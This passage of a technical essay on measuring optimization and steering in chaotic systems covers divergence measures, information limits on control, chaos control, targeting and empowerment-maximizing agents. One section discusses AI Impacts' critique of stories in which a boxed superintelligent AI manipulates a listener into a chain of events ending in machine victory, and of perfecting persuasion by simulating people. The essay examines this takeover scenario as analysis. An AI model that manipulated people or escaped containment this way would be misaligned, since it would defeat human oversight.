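The reason is that the reading depends on the start as well as on the kick, and the agent has matched one to the other. The first layer must therefore include both. If the reference agent ignores the start X when it chooses its action A, the divergence of the pair is

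D(A, X) = D(A) + I(A; X)

and this is the true limit on the bits of optimization further on. An agent can get these bits by favouring some actions over others, which raises D(A), or by fitting its actions to the state, which raises I(A; X). The agent that always aims for one cell gets all 8 bits from the second term.

### Divergence in a chaotic system

How much of this optimization survives chaos depends on whether we compare exact states or sensor readings. In the baker's map, which kneads a square like dough, every state has exactly one predecessor, so the map is invertible. If the reference distribution spreads the state evenly over the square and an agent confines it to the leftmost 256th, the divergence between the two is 8 bits. An invertible map only moves the states around, so the divergence between exact states remains 8 bits forever.

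A sensor that divides the square into 256 vertical columns also registers 8 bits at the start. Its reading falls by one bit with each step and is zero from step 8 on. By then the map has stretched the strip across the full width of the square, and later steps cut and stack it into ever thinner layers. By the exact-state score, a butterfly would count as optimizing the weather for as long as the atmosphere follows deterministic, invertible rules. The coarse score drops to zero once the difference is too fine for the sensor to detect. It is the better guide to whether anyone has steered the weather, because a storm is a coarse outcome.

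Coarse divergence can also rise before it falls. Suppose an agent in the doubling map starts at 0.3 and confines its kick to the 2⁻²⁸-wide interval that leads to one chosen cell at step 20. Compared with an even spread of kicks, this is 8 bits of optimization from the moment of the kick. The sensor shows none of these bits up to step 11, all 8 at step 20, and none again from step 28. Wentworth's theorem permits this because a sensor reading is only part of a layer, and the kick also affects digits the sensor can't read. The theorem does rule out a reading with more than the original 8 bits.

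### Objections to the choice of reference

Using "do nothing" as the reference can produce absurd scores, though it is a natural choice. Without a kick, a system that starts at 0.3 is at 0.8 at step 20. If the reference agent certainly does nothing and its start is known exactly, every other state has a reference probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero and any kick scores infinitely many bits. The score based on the sensor reading is also infinite if the kick changes the cell.

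If the reference agent has a one-in-a-million chance of kicking at random, the score becomes finite, but it is still not a sensible measure of steering. An agent that deliberately brings about some other cell scores log₂(256 × 1,000,000), or 27.9 bits, but an agent that always kicks at random still scores 19.8 bits, although it steers nothing. Most of the score comes from the reference agent's small chance of acting, and chaos spreads that small probability over the whole range of outcomes.

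Readers of Wentworth's theorem raised a related objection. If an agent shifts a bell curve of outcomes by ten standard deviations, the divergence is 72 bits, but the outcomes are spread just as widely as before. One reader suggested always using a uniform distribution as the reference, so that the score measures only how narrowly the outcomes are spread. This avoids infinite scores when the number of outcomes is finite, but the score then includes narrowing that would have happened without the agent, such as the marble settling at the bottom of its bowl.

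*[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a forum post, expresses doubt that any choice can be objective. If optimization means pushing the world into improbable states, an asteroid that hits a planet might count as optimizing. But astronomers could have predicted the collision years ahead, so it was not improbable to them. Likewise, the success of Elon Musk's companies would not have surprised a sufficiently powerful predictor. On this view, the number of bits depends on how much the observer knows.

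People who replied defended comparing the actual world with one in which the asteroid or the entrepreneur does not exist. They argued that a perfect predictor can foresee what an optimizer will achieve, but the optimizer still has to act for it to happen. One commenter added that credit need not sum to 100 percent, because a ten-link chain fails if any link does, so each link is fully responsible. This is a fair defence of causal responsibility, but it applies equally to every number in a long sum when the outcome is whether the total is odd or even. It also does not solve the amplifier's problem, since removing a butterfly changes which storms occur too.

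A better comparison, which Wentworth uses in later work, is between the agent and the same agent with a different goal. The agent receives a randomly drawn goal G, acts on it, and produces an outcome Y. Its bits of optimization are the largest mutual information I(G; Y) that any way of acting on the goal can achieve. This mutual information is how much someone who knows nothing else could learn about the goal from the outcome. The measure no longer requires an outside reference, and an agent that kicks at random scores zero. In the doubling map, agents that know 28, 24 and 20 digits of the starting point score 8, 4 and 0 bits at step 20. Because the goal varies, the measure also fits the requirement that steering must work for whichever outcome in a range the agent chooses.

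### The limit set by information gathered

Touchette and Lloyd proved how much an agent must observe in order to control a system. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as the reduction of entropy, because a controller that holds a system near a target has narrowed its possible states. They accept that control requires more than this, since the states must also be the right ones. If X is the initial state, A the action and X′ the final state, their bound is

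H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; A)

ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that any action can achieve without observation, from any distribution of starting states. Each bit the controller learns about the state can therefore remove at most one more bit of entropy.

Their 2004 paper gives a short proof. Once a controller has made its observation and settled on an action a, it is in the position of a blind controller that faces a narrower range of starting states. A blind controller can remove at most ΔH_open, so

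H(X′ | a) ≥ H(X | a) − ΔH_open

Averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | A) ≥ H(X | A) − ΔH_open. Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | A), and therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X | A) − ΔH_open. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(X′) ≤ I(X; A) + ΔH_open, since H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information I(X; A). The maximum in ΔH_open has to cover all starting distributions because the observation may leave the controller with a narrow one, from which a blind action removes an unusually large amount of entropy.

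Their simplest example is a bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip, like the lamp in the corridor. Without observing the lamp, neither action reduces the uncertainty about its state, so ΔH_open is zero. A person who sees the lamp can remove the whole bit of uncertainty. Someone who misjudges it one time in ten gathers 0.53 bits of information and can remove that much uncertainty. A person who could smash the lamp would not need to observe it, because smashing it would make its final state certain.

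A controller can also fail to use the information it gathers. In another example from the 2004 paper, a controller measures a state with some random error and subtracts the measurement, aiming for zero. If the error is as large as the state's own variation, the controller gathers half a bit of information but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the state, because it replaces the original variation with its own error. Subtracting half of the measurement instead reduces the uncertainty by the full half bit.

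The 2004 paper also proves a result that makes steering harder to detect from records of behaviour. If every action changes the entropy by the same fixed amount, a controller makes full use of its information only if I(X′; A) is zero, meaning that its actions carry no information about the outcome. For example, someone who always wants a lamp on flips the switch only when it is off, say half the time, and the lamp always ends up on. The mutual information between the flip and the lamp's final state is zero, although the person has complete control. In a chaotic amplifier with a known start, by contrast, knowing an agent's random kicks is enough to know the outcome, even if the agent has no goal.

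For the doubling map over 20 steps, ΔH_open is zero, because no blind kick can narrow a distribution that the map is spreading out. An agent that steers the state into a chosen cell removes 8 bits of entropy, so its kick must carry at least 8 bits of information about the starting state. The kick of the agent that knows 28 digits carries exactly 8 bits, because it depends only on digits 21 to 28. The map deletes the first 20 digits before the sensor takes its reading. The agent needs an instrument accurate to 28 digits only because ordinary instruments do not supply the later digits without the earlier ones.

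To hold a chaotic system in a small region, a controller must keep receiving information about the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller that does not know the state "merely acts as a perturbation to the system". While the region does not yet fill the range, chaos raises the entropy by an average of λ bits per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, so the controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep the entropy constant. To hold the state in an interval of width ε, it must measure the state to within ε × 2^(−λ).

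They tested this on the logistic map, with a controller that slightly adjusted the parameter r whenever the state came near a chosen point. They simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four target points, with Lyapunov exponents between 0.25 and 0.79 bits per step. When the sensor divided the range into equal cells, the width of the controlled region was always slightly above the theoretical minimum. When the sensor made random errors, the region was clearly wider than the minimum, because the controller reacted to the errors as strongly as to the state.

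### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers reached a similar limit from a practical problem, in which a sensor sends its measurements to a controller over a link with a limited capacity. *Control Capacity* (2017) states the result for the system

x′ = ax + u + w

where u is the control and w is bounded noise. The data-rate theorem says that the controller can keep x within bounds if it receives more than log₂|a| bits per step, and that it cannot do so with less.

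A short calculation shows why. Suppose the controller knows x to within an interval of width L. One step stretches the interval to aL, for positive a, and noise of width w makes it aL + w. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the state. The new width is

L′ = (aL + w) / 2^R

For a = 2 and one bit per step, L′ = L + w/2, so the uncertainty grows without bound. With two bits per step, it settles at w/2. The controller's action can move the interval to a target position but cannot narrow it.

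*Control Capacity* represents the state as a stack of binary digits that moves upward at each step, with noise entering from below. If the system multiplies its state by a at each step, the controller must cancel log₂ a digits per step to stop the stack from growing, and it can cancel only digits it knows. The digits of the doubling map move the same way, except that the map deletes the leading digit. Near any point where we want to hold it, the doubling map behaves like this system with a = 2, so stabilizing the linearized map under noise requires observing more than one bit per step.

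The Lyapunov exponent is thus both the rate at which the doubling map raises the empowerment of an agent with very fine kicks and the minimum rate at which an agent has to observe the map to hold it in place. In a more chaotic system, small actions have larger effects sooner, but an agent has to observe the system at a higher rate to direct those effects.

For a system with several state variables, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum rate as the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which deviations grow in the system's unstable directions. The same formula, applied to the linearized system, gives the minimum rate for holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium point. Linearization works well for such local tasks but almost never for global ones, such as stabilizing a system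 from any starting state.

*Ergodicity of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2021) reports that the data rate must exceed the topological feedback entropy to keep a nonlinear system inside a bounded region. To cover all possible starting states, the controller needs more distinct action sequences as time goes on, and this entropy roughly measures how fast that number grows.

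Sahai and Mitter show in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that a noisy link must still have a capacity of at least log₂ of the growth factor, but that this may not be enough for good control. If the link can never deliver a message with complete certainty, an occasional run of errors lets the state grow exponentially before the controller can correct it. The probability of a large excursion then falls no faster than a power of its size, so large excursions remain fairly common.

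### What one observed bit can unlock

The bound on entropy suggests that each observed bit allows one bit of optimization. Wentworth asked whether this holds in general, using the measure I(G; Y), and conjectured that an agent that observes N more bits can perform at most N more bits of optimization. An XOR fits the conjecture, since seeing the hidden bit raises the agent's score from zero to one.

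Discussion on the forum soon produced counterexamples. In one, the agent sends an n-digit binary number, and a hidden fair bit determines whether even or odd numbers get through. All others become zero. An agent that sees the hidden bit can always choose a number of the right kind, which gives it n − 1 bits of optimization, compared with about n/2 for an agent that doesn't see it. With 1,000 digits, observing one bit therefore adds almost 500 bits of optimization.

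Wentworth accepted as decisive a counterexample involving a lock, in which the agent can set a million bits of the outcome only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. If the agent has to guess, it achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimization on average, but if it knows the password, it achieves about a million bits. Observing the 50 bits of the password therefore multiplies its optimization by about 2⁵⁰, a doubling for each bit.

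Participants guessed that observing a single bit can at most double the bits of optimization, plus a small constant, though some suspected that there was no limit. For a fair bit, a short argument supports the guess. An agent that cannot see the bit can assume a value and act optimally for it. It will be right half the time, and whoever reads the outcome loses at most 1 bit of information by not knowing when the agent was right. The blind agent therefore achieves at least half as many bits of optimization as the observing agent, minus 1, so observing the bit can at most double the bits of optimization and add two.

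The lock is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd because their ΔH_open covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain. An agent could then open the lock without observing anything, so ΔH_open already includes the million bits. The formula D(A) + I(A; X) gives the same answer, since the million bits come from the agent's choice of message and the observation supplies only the 50 bits that make that choice effective.

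One participant objected that the world rarely works like a lock. Another answered that knowing which catalyst to use for making ammonia takes few bits and yields enormous amounts of fertilizer. In any case, the doubling map does not work like a lock. For an agent that wants to choose the cell at step 20, the first 20 digits of the starting point are worth nothing, the next eight are worth one bit each, and the rest are worth nothing.

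## Can an agent that knows a chaotic system steer it?

An agent that knows the doubling map's starting point to within 2⁻²⁸ can steer the state at step 20 by 8 bits, which equals its empowerment. This is the strongest reason to take a high empowerment score in a chaotic system seriously. Empowerment computed from the exact state is the control an agent would have if it knew enough, and better instruments could supply that knowledge. In a stable system, such as a marble in a bowl, no instrument would help an agent choose the final state with an early push.

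In *The control of chaos*, Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) similarly compare chaotic and non-chaotic systems. Changing what a non-chaotic system does generally takes pushes about as large as the system's own movements, whereas tiny pushes at the right moments can make a chaotic system produce any of a very large number of behaviours. Physicists have deliberately controlled chaotic systems this way since about 1990.

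### Holding a system on an unstable orbit

A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The doubling map, for example, has a cycle of 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and another of 1/3 and 2/3. These orbits are unstable, so even the smallest deviation grows until the system leaves the orbit. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) how to hold a system on such an orbit with small changes to one adjustable parameter, such as the setting of a valve.

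The experimenter first records the system running freely. If it moves in continuous time, the experimenter notes its state whenever it crosses a chosen surface, which gives a map from each crossing to the next. An orbit that crosses the surface once per cycle is a fixed point of this map. The experimenter finds several periodic orbits in the record and picks the one on which the system performs best. The experimenter doesn't need the system's equations, because repeated measurements of a single variable are enough to reconstruct the map near the orbit.

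The next step is to wait until the trajectory passes near the chosen fixed point. This happens without any help, because a chaotic trajectory eventually comes close to every point in the region where it moves. In the simplest case, the state near the fixed point behaves like a ball on a saddle, which rolls towards the middle from the front or back and away from it towards the sides. Deviations from the fixed point likewise shrink along a stable direction and grow along an unstable one, so a state exactly on the stable direction approaches the fixed point by itself.

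When the system is close enough, the experimenter changes the parameter slightly so that the next state falls on the stable direction. Let ξₙ be the deviation from the fixed point at crossing n, and let p be the change in the parameter. Changing the parameter moves the fixed point by pg, where g is a vector that the experimenter has measured beforehand. Near the fixed point, the map is approximately

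ξₙ₊₁ = pg + M(ξₙ − pg)

where M is the table of the map's slopes. Write u(ξ) for the component of a deviation along the unstable direction. M multiplies that component by a factor λ, whose size is greater than 1, so

u(ξₙ₊₁) = p u(g) + λ[u(ξₙ) − p u(g)]

The next state lies on the stable direction if this is zero, which gives

p = λ u(ξₙ) / [(λ − 1) u(g)]

If the required change exceeds the largest allowed value p\*, the experimenter leaves the parameter alone and keeps waiting. Otherwise, one correction would ideally be enough, but the formula is approximate and noise disturbs the system, so the experimenter measures and corrects again at each crossing.

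Smaller corrections mean a longer wait, because the system must come closer before they can work. Ott and colleagues derived that the average wait grows in proportion to p\* to the power −γ, with

γ = 1 + ln|λ| / (2 ln(1/|λₛ|))

where λₛ is the factor by which deviations shrink along the stable direction. They tested this on the Hénon map, (x, y) → (A − x² + 0.3y, x), using 128 random starting points for each size of correction. The results followed the predicted trend with some scatter. For their value A = 1.4, γ is about 1.18, so making the largest correction ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer.

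Noise does no serious harm as long as it is small enough for the corrections to cancel. An occasional larger disturbance throws the system off the orbit, and the experimenter has to wait for the system to return. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, the Hénon map stayed near the fixed point most of the time, and bursts of chaos were rarer when the noise was weaker.

The doubling map is simpler because it has only one direction, which is unstable. Suppose the agent can now measure the state and kick it at every step, by up to 2⁻²⁰ either way. To hold the state on the cycle of 1/3 and 2/3, the agent kicks it onto the cycle whenever the cycle is within reach. If the agent's measurements are accurate to within 2⁻³⁰, and random jolts of up to 2⁻³⁰ hit the state at every step, then after the first kick onto the cycle the agent never needs one larger than 2⁻²⁸, a 256th of its limit. If it stopped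 kicking, the state would typically leave the two sensor cells that contain the cycle after about twenty steps.

### What experimenters gain from chaos

The encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006) describes a chemical reactor in which the amounts of the chemicals vary chaotically even though the inflow is steady. Under suitable conditions, the reactor's average output is a weighted average of the outputs it would have on its periodic orbits. Some orbits therefore do better than the average, and small adjustments to one inflow can hold the reactor on one of them. The number of orbits grows exponentially with their length, but the best or nearly best performance typically occurs on a short one, so the experimenter rarely needs to find many.

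Boccaletti and colleagues list successful experiments on lasers, chemical reactions, electronic circuits, a rabbit heart and a slice of brain tissue. They also describe an electrical oscillator whose positive and negative voltage peaks follow each other in a seemingly random order. A person can use small current pulses to make the peaks spell out a binary message of their choice, so each peak represents one bit of their influence over the oscillator.

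Ott and colleagues concluded that engineers might sometimes want to build chaos into a system that has to serve several purposes, since small changes could switch it from one orbit to another. They also speculated that the brain may need chaos to regulate the bodies of higher life forms. The experiments don't test that idea, but they show that a chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes can be used to control real equipment. Small corrections can keep a system on an unstable orbit that it already contains, but they cannot create an orbit of a completely different kind.

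### Targeting

Waiting for the system to come near the chosen orbit can take too long. In the doubling map, with kicks of up to 2⁻²⁰ in either direction, the agent would wait about half a million steps on average before it could move the state onto the cycle of 1/3 and 2/3. In 1990, Shinbrot, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to use the system's sensitivity to reach the chosen orbit sooner, a technique called targeting.

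Bollt (1995), in *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport*, illustrates steering a chaotic system with the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x). The state starts at 0.4 and the target is 0.8. The parameter r is normally 3.9 but can be set anywhere from 3.8 to 4 for one step. That step can put the state anywhere between 0.91 and 0.96, and two further steps at r = 3.9 stretch this range to 0.50–0.84, which contains the target. A computer can then work backwards to find the setting that reaches the target, r = 3.83189. If r had stayed at 3.9, the state after three steps would have been 0.70.

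In one dimension, the travel time depends mainly on how long the effects of the possible kicks take to spread over the whole range. In two dimensions, the effects spread along a thin curve that may miss a small target. The solution is to follow these effects forwards in time and the target backwards.

The baker's map shows how small pushes can shorten the travel time to a target. If the agent can push the state sideways by up to 2⁻²⁰, twenty steps stretch the possible states into a line across the full width of the square. Let the target be a square with sides of 2⁻ᵐ. Each step backwards in time doubles the target's height and halves its width, so after m steps back it is a thin strip running the full height of the square. The horizontal line must cross this strip, so the agent can reach the target in 20 + m steps. Without control, a typical trajectory visits the target about once in 2²ᵐ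 steps.

With targeting, the agent reaches a target a thousandth of the square wide in 30 steps, while the uncontrolled system takes about a million. If the target is a thousand times narrower, the agent needs only ten more steps, but the uncontrolled system takes a million times longer. In general, according to Macau and Grebogi (2008) in *Controlling Chaos*, the travel time with targeting typically grows with the logarithm of 1/ε for a target of size ε, whereas the average wait without control grows like (1/ε)^D, where D is the dimension of the set on which the system moves.

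Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues carried out the first laboratory demonstration, described in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992). Bollt reports a laboratory test by Shinbrot's group on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a metal strip whose stiffness varies with a magnetic field. Baptista and Caldas give results for two simple maps in *Easy-to-implement method to target nonlinear systems* (1998), and *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) gives a result for a continuous-time system.

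| System | Time without targeting | Time with targeting | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | About 2,400 steps | 8 steps | Baptista and Caldas |
| Hénon map | 5,039 steps | 12 steps in the 1990 paper, 7 with a later method | Baptista and Caldas |
| Magnetoelastic ribbon | 500 steps | 20 steps on average | Bollt |
| Double rotor, a simulated machine | About 10¹¹ steps | 35 steps on average | Bollt |
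| Chaotic flow with three variables | 10¹⁰ time units | About 10 time units | *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* |

The largest ratios in the table are partly due to tiny targets, which an uncontrolled system almost never hits. The number of steps with targeting better measures what the agent can do, and it is small in every row.

Targeting with a single kick requires great precision. To bring the doubling map within reach of its two-point cycle in about twenty steps, the agent would need about forty binary digits of precision in both its knowledge of the starting point and its kick. If it instead remeasures the state and corrects its aim at every step, thirty digits are enough each time. Bollt notes that recomputing the kick at each step also allows for noise and small errors in the model.

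Another way to avoid very precise kicks is to use a sequence of rough ones. Baptista and Caldas allowed only three settings of the parameter: the normal value, one slightly above it and one slightly below it. In their logistic-map example, the computer found a sequence of eight settings that reached a target 0.0002 wide. There are 6,561 possible sequences of that length, so if their end points were evenly spread over the map's range, they would be about 0.0001 apart. Choosing one of these sequences provides 12.7 bits, which is about as many as hitting the target required. The computer could find the right sequence only because it knew the starting point and the rule.

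### A low-fuel route to a comet

Ott gives a spacecraft as an early example of targeting. In 1982, NASA scientists began to plan an encounter with the comet Giacobini-Zinner, which would arrive in 1985. A new launch would have been expensive, but ISEE-3, a probe from an earlier mission, was still in space with a little fuel left. Robert Farquhar and colleagues found a complicated route that the probe could follow with its remaining fuel. On the last part of the route, the probe passed very close to the Moon, whose gravity sent it out of the Earth–Moon system towards the comet. In 1985 it became the first spacecraft to encounter a comet, after a journey that Bollt puts at more than fifty million miles.

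Ott says that the plan depended on chaos in the probe's free motion under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. A small engine burn before a close pass changes the later path far more than the same burn would in empty space. The engineers could use this because they knew the equations very accurately, disturbances to the probe were small, and its motion involved only a few variables.

Bollt applied targeting to a simplified model of the same system and found a chaotic route from an orbit around the Earth to one around the Moon. The engines had to supply 38 percent less total change in speed than on a standard transfer orbit, because gravity supplied some of it.

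These conditions are unusual. The double-rotor result in the table used a library of 10,000 points on known paths to the target. That was enough because the system moves on a set of dimension only 2.8. On a set of dimension d, the gap between neighbouring points in a library of N points scales as N^(−1/d), so covering a set of dimension 28 equally well would take about 10⁴⁰ points. A system with several unstable directions also needs a correction for each of them, made either simultaneously with several controls or one after another. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still called the control of patterns in spatially extended systems, such as turbulent fluids, an open question.

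### Control experiments on model weather

The atmosphere is a spatially extended system, and meteorologists have begun to test control methods on much simpler models of it. In 2022, Miyoshi and Sun introduced the control simulation experiment. In this experiment, one run of a model stands in for the real atmosphere. The controller has only observations of that run, with random errors, and must use them to decide when and how to nudge it.

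Lorenz's three-variable system from 1963 has a trajectory shaped like a butterfly's two wings, and it switches unpredictably from one wing to the other. One control method tries to keep it on one wing. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes this method and repeats it for comparison with a new one. The controller keeps an ensemble of slightly different forecasts and corrects them with each new observation. It then runs the forecasts further ahead. If some of them switch wings, the controller picks one that switches and one that stays, and uses them to calculate a nudge, which it scales to a fixed size.

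The comparison in the 2024 paper ran for 128,000 time steps, and the controller received new observations every eight steps. It looked 10, 50, 100 or 300 steps ahead. Each nudge changed the simulated atmosphere and therefore all later observations, so the experiment had to generate observations as the simulation ran, rather than all in advance as a forecasting experiment can.

An agent that plans further ahead may need only a smaller kick, because the kick has more time to grow, but forecast errors grow over the same period. Errors also grow between observations, which limits how far apart the observations can be. In the doubling map with measurement errors and jolts of up to 2⁻³⁰, an agent that observes and kicks every nine steps can hold the two-point cycle, though it may sometimes need its largest kick. With a gap of ten steps, the deviation from the cycle can grow to twice the size of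 that kick. A mistake in the agent's model acts much like an extra jolt at every step, so it shortens the longest safe gap.

In 2023, Ouyang, Tokuda and Kotsuki extended these experiments by looking for ways to intervene less often in the three-variable system, and Sun, Miyoshi and Richard extended them to extreme events in the Lorenz-96 model. In this model, variables arranged in a ring affect their neighbours, somewhat like weather at points around a circle of latitude. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme weather modification* (2024) also uses the Lorenz-96 model for control simulation experiments.

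*Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the system itself changes. It uses a Lorenz-96 model with eight variables and alters the forcing, the term that supplies energy. Stronger forcing makes the system range much more widely. A reservoir computer is a type of neural network in which only the output layer needs training. A controller based on one kept the system close to its original range of states under both stronger and weaker forcing. Without control, the system strayed much further.

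This controller had an easier goal than producing a particular storm. The experiment measured the system's distance from its original attractor (the set of states among which it normally moves), and any state in that set counted as success. The controller could therefore restore the model's usual climate without determining its weather on any particular day.

### How far ahead anyone can steer the weather

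In real weather, small errors eventually spoil forecasts and plans. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of an investigation by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, puts the limit of weather prediction at about 10 days. Beyond that, averages of past weather give better forecasts than detailed simulations.

This limit depends on the size of the initial errors as well as on the system's chaos. With Lorenz's doubling time of about three days for large-scale errors, a month of extra warning would require initial errors about a thousand times smaller. Even this may be too optimistic, because small-scale errors grow much faster. Once forecasters have removed the large-scale errors, halving the small-scale ones adds only hours of warning.

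An agent trying to choose next month's storms with one nudge today would face the same limit, because it would have to forecast the storms with and without the nudge.

The control experiments also don't show whether a disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat could grow into a storm. A model with three or eight variables doesn't include air currents that small, or the friction that Pielke and colleagues say would stop them. A small nudge in these models is a slight change to a large-scale variable rather than a disturbance in a small place.

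### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

AI Impacts argues that, because of chaos, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not predict some things. It compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so greater intelligence brings no advantage. Computers have shown that chess can be played much better than humans play it. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, because tiny errors grow with each bounce. The best possible planner is therefore not much better than a person.

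One target of the argument is a type of story about a superintelligent AI shut in a box. The AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events too complicated for humans to follow that ends in the machines' victory. AI Impacts calls arguments of this kind ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on a chaotic process that no intelligence could predict. Like the doubling-map agent with a single kick and too few digits, the AI would affect what happened later but could not choose the effect.

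AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to people. It argues that chaos in networks of neurons typically makes their activity unpredictable in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original. A superintelligence therefore could not find the perfect way to persuade someone by testing sentences on a simulation of that person. This argument is less convincing than the one about pinball, because a manipulator cares about a coarse outcome, such as whether someone agrees, which can be predictable even if the firing of each neuron is not. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is clearly predictable and leaves open how much depends on chaos.

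The page also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters more for short-term goals than for long-term ones, where detailed prediction fails and rules of thumb work best. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people helped by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this conclusion because good rules of thumb are hard to find, and many things that people do badly don't seem to be inherently unpredictable. Extra intelligence still helps, although chaos reduces the benefit.

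Better measurement raises the ceiling, but only slightly. In the doubling map, each extra binary digit of precision adds one more step of prediction. A superintelligence with the same instruments as a human forecaster could use its data better, but it could not recover details that the instruments never recorded. Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely anyone can measure the state of a physical system.

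A stronger reply is that an agent need not predict far ahead if it can act again later. An agent that kicks the doubling map at the start to choose its cell at step 100 would have to know the starting point to 108 digits. If it can wait until step 80, then measure the state and kick it, 28 digits are enough. AI Impacts makes the same point about weather, which people can partly control, for example by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust what they do every day. The ceiling therefore applies mainly to plans that an agent starts and then leaves alone. An agent that keeps measuring and correcting the system can keep steering it if it receives information at least as fast as the data-rate theorem requires and its corrections are strong enough.

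Other people may be steering the same system towards different goals. Someone who notices a small push early can cancel it with an equally small one, so an agent that acts once has little chance against an opponent who acts every day. A related problem arises in markets, where traders who find a pattern that predicts prices change those prices by trading on it, and the pattern may disappear.

An agent can also choose goals that depend less on chaos, and it may then achieve them with very little influence over the chaotic details. AI Impacts observes that a pinball player can do better by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. City planners likewise try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, which prevents chaotic changes instead of predicting them. A town can build stronger houses to survive storms without knowing when the storms will come.

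## What do agents that maximize these measures do?

In the control experiments described so far, a person chose the orbit, target or climate that the controller had to reach or maintain. Some researchers instead give a simulated machine no goal except to raise its own empowerment or a related score. In several small simulations, these machines swing up to an unstable balance point and stay there, rather than thrashing about as they might if high scores in unstable systems meant only that small actions have large effects.

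### A pendulum with a weak motor

Tiomkin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. Its motor can apply a torque of at most 1 newton metre in either direction, while gravity exerts up to 9.8 newton metres. The motor can therefore hold the pendulum only about 6 degrees from hanging straight down. To reach the top, it has to swing the pendulum back and forth, pushing in time with the motion. Without friction, the pendulum needs 19.6 joules more energy at the top than at the bottom, so the motor must push at full strength through a total of at least 19.6 radians, about three full turns.

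The program had no instruction to reach the top. At each moment, it used the sensitivity-matrix formula to compute the empowerment of the state that each possible torque would lead to next, measured over the following half second. It then chose the torque that led to the highest value. At first, the motor pushed at full strength. After about 13 seconds the pendulum reached the top, and the motor then held it there with very small torques.

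Agents that used either of two related scores, the control Lyapunov exponent or a variant of causal entropic forcing, did the same in about 10 seconds. Causal entropic forcing maximizes the entropy of a system's possible future paths, but the variant counts only the differences that the agent's first action can make.

The swing-up takes much longer than half a second, so during the first swings the agent's calculation did not extend to the top. The agent reached the top because empowerment rises along the way. Tiomkin and colleagues found that a map of empowerment over all angles and speeds resembles the map engineers would compute for a controller explicitly designed to balance the pendulum.

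The same method balanced a double pendulum, which can move chaotically, with both links upright. The motor again had a limit of 1 and acted only on the joint between the links, so it could not push the system in every direction. In a third test, the agent balanced a 1-kilogram pole on a 10-kilogram cart by pushing the cart.

### Why an unstable balance point scores highest

Near the top, gravity pulls the pendulum further away from the balance point, while near the bottom it pulls the pendulum back. Let ω = √(g/l), which is 3.13 per second for this pendulum. If a small kick gives a resting pendulum the speed v, its angle after t seconds is approximately

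at the top: θ = v sinh(ωt)/ω

at the bottom: θ = v sin(ωt)/ω

A kick of 0.1 radians per second moves the pendulum 4.2 degrees in half a second at the top, but only 1.8 degrees at the bottom. For a weak agent that kicks once and reads the angle with fixed sensor noise, the capacity grows with the square of this distance, so it is about five times higher at the top.

Empowerment decreases on both sides of the balance point, so an agent that acts to increase it brings the pendulum back whenever it drifts away. Sensitivity alone would not keep the pendulum there, since any deviation from the top grows by a factor of 4.8 in half a second. The motor can return the pendulum to the top if the pendulum is at rest and less than about 6 degrees from vertical. Further out, gravity is stronger than the motor and the pendulum falls. The instability helps the agent because a slight push is enough to leave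 the balance point in either direction or to stay there.

The empowerment score does not include these corrections. It counts open-loop sequences of torques, whereas the agent acts in a closed loop, recalculating the score from the current state at every step. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani develop a version of empowerment that accounts for feedback. In the pendulum simulation, the agent can correct its position because the program gives it the state. By the data-rate theorem, a controller that relied on a sensor would need more than 4.5 bits per second to hold the pendulum upright.

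The doubling map has no such balance point. Over 20 steps, empowerment is 8 bits from every starting point, so an empowerment maximizer would have no reason to prefer one state to another. It can act purposefully only where sensitivity varies from state to state.

### Earlier and later demonstrations

Jung, Polani and Stone had already balanced a pendulum this way in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), using a stronger motor that could apply up to 5 newton metres. Their agent compared all 125 sequences of three torques, each chosen from five settings. It behaved almost like a controller optimized to reach the top as fast as possible.

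They also simulated a bicycle that stops for good once it leans more than 12 degrees. After a fall, no action makes any difference, so empowerment is zero. The agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the cases where it failed, no controller could have prevented the fall.

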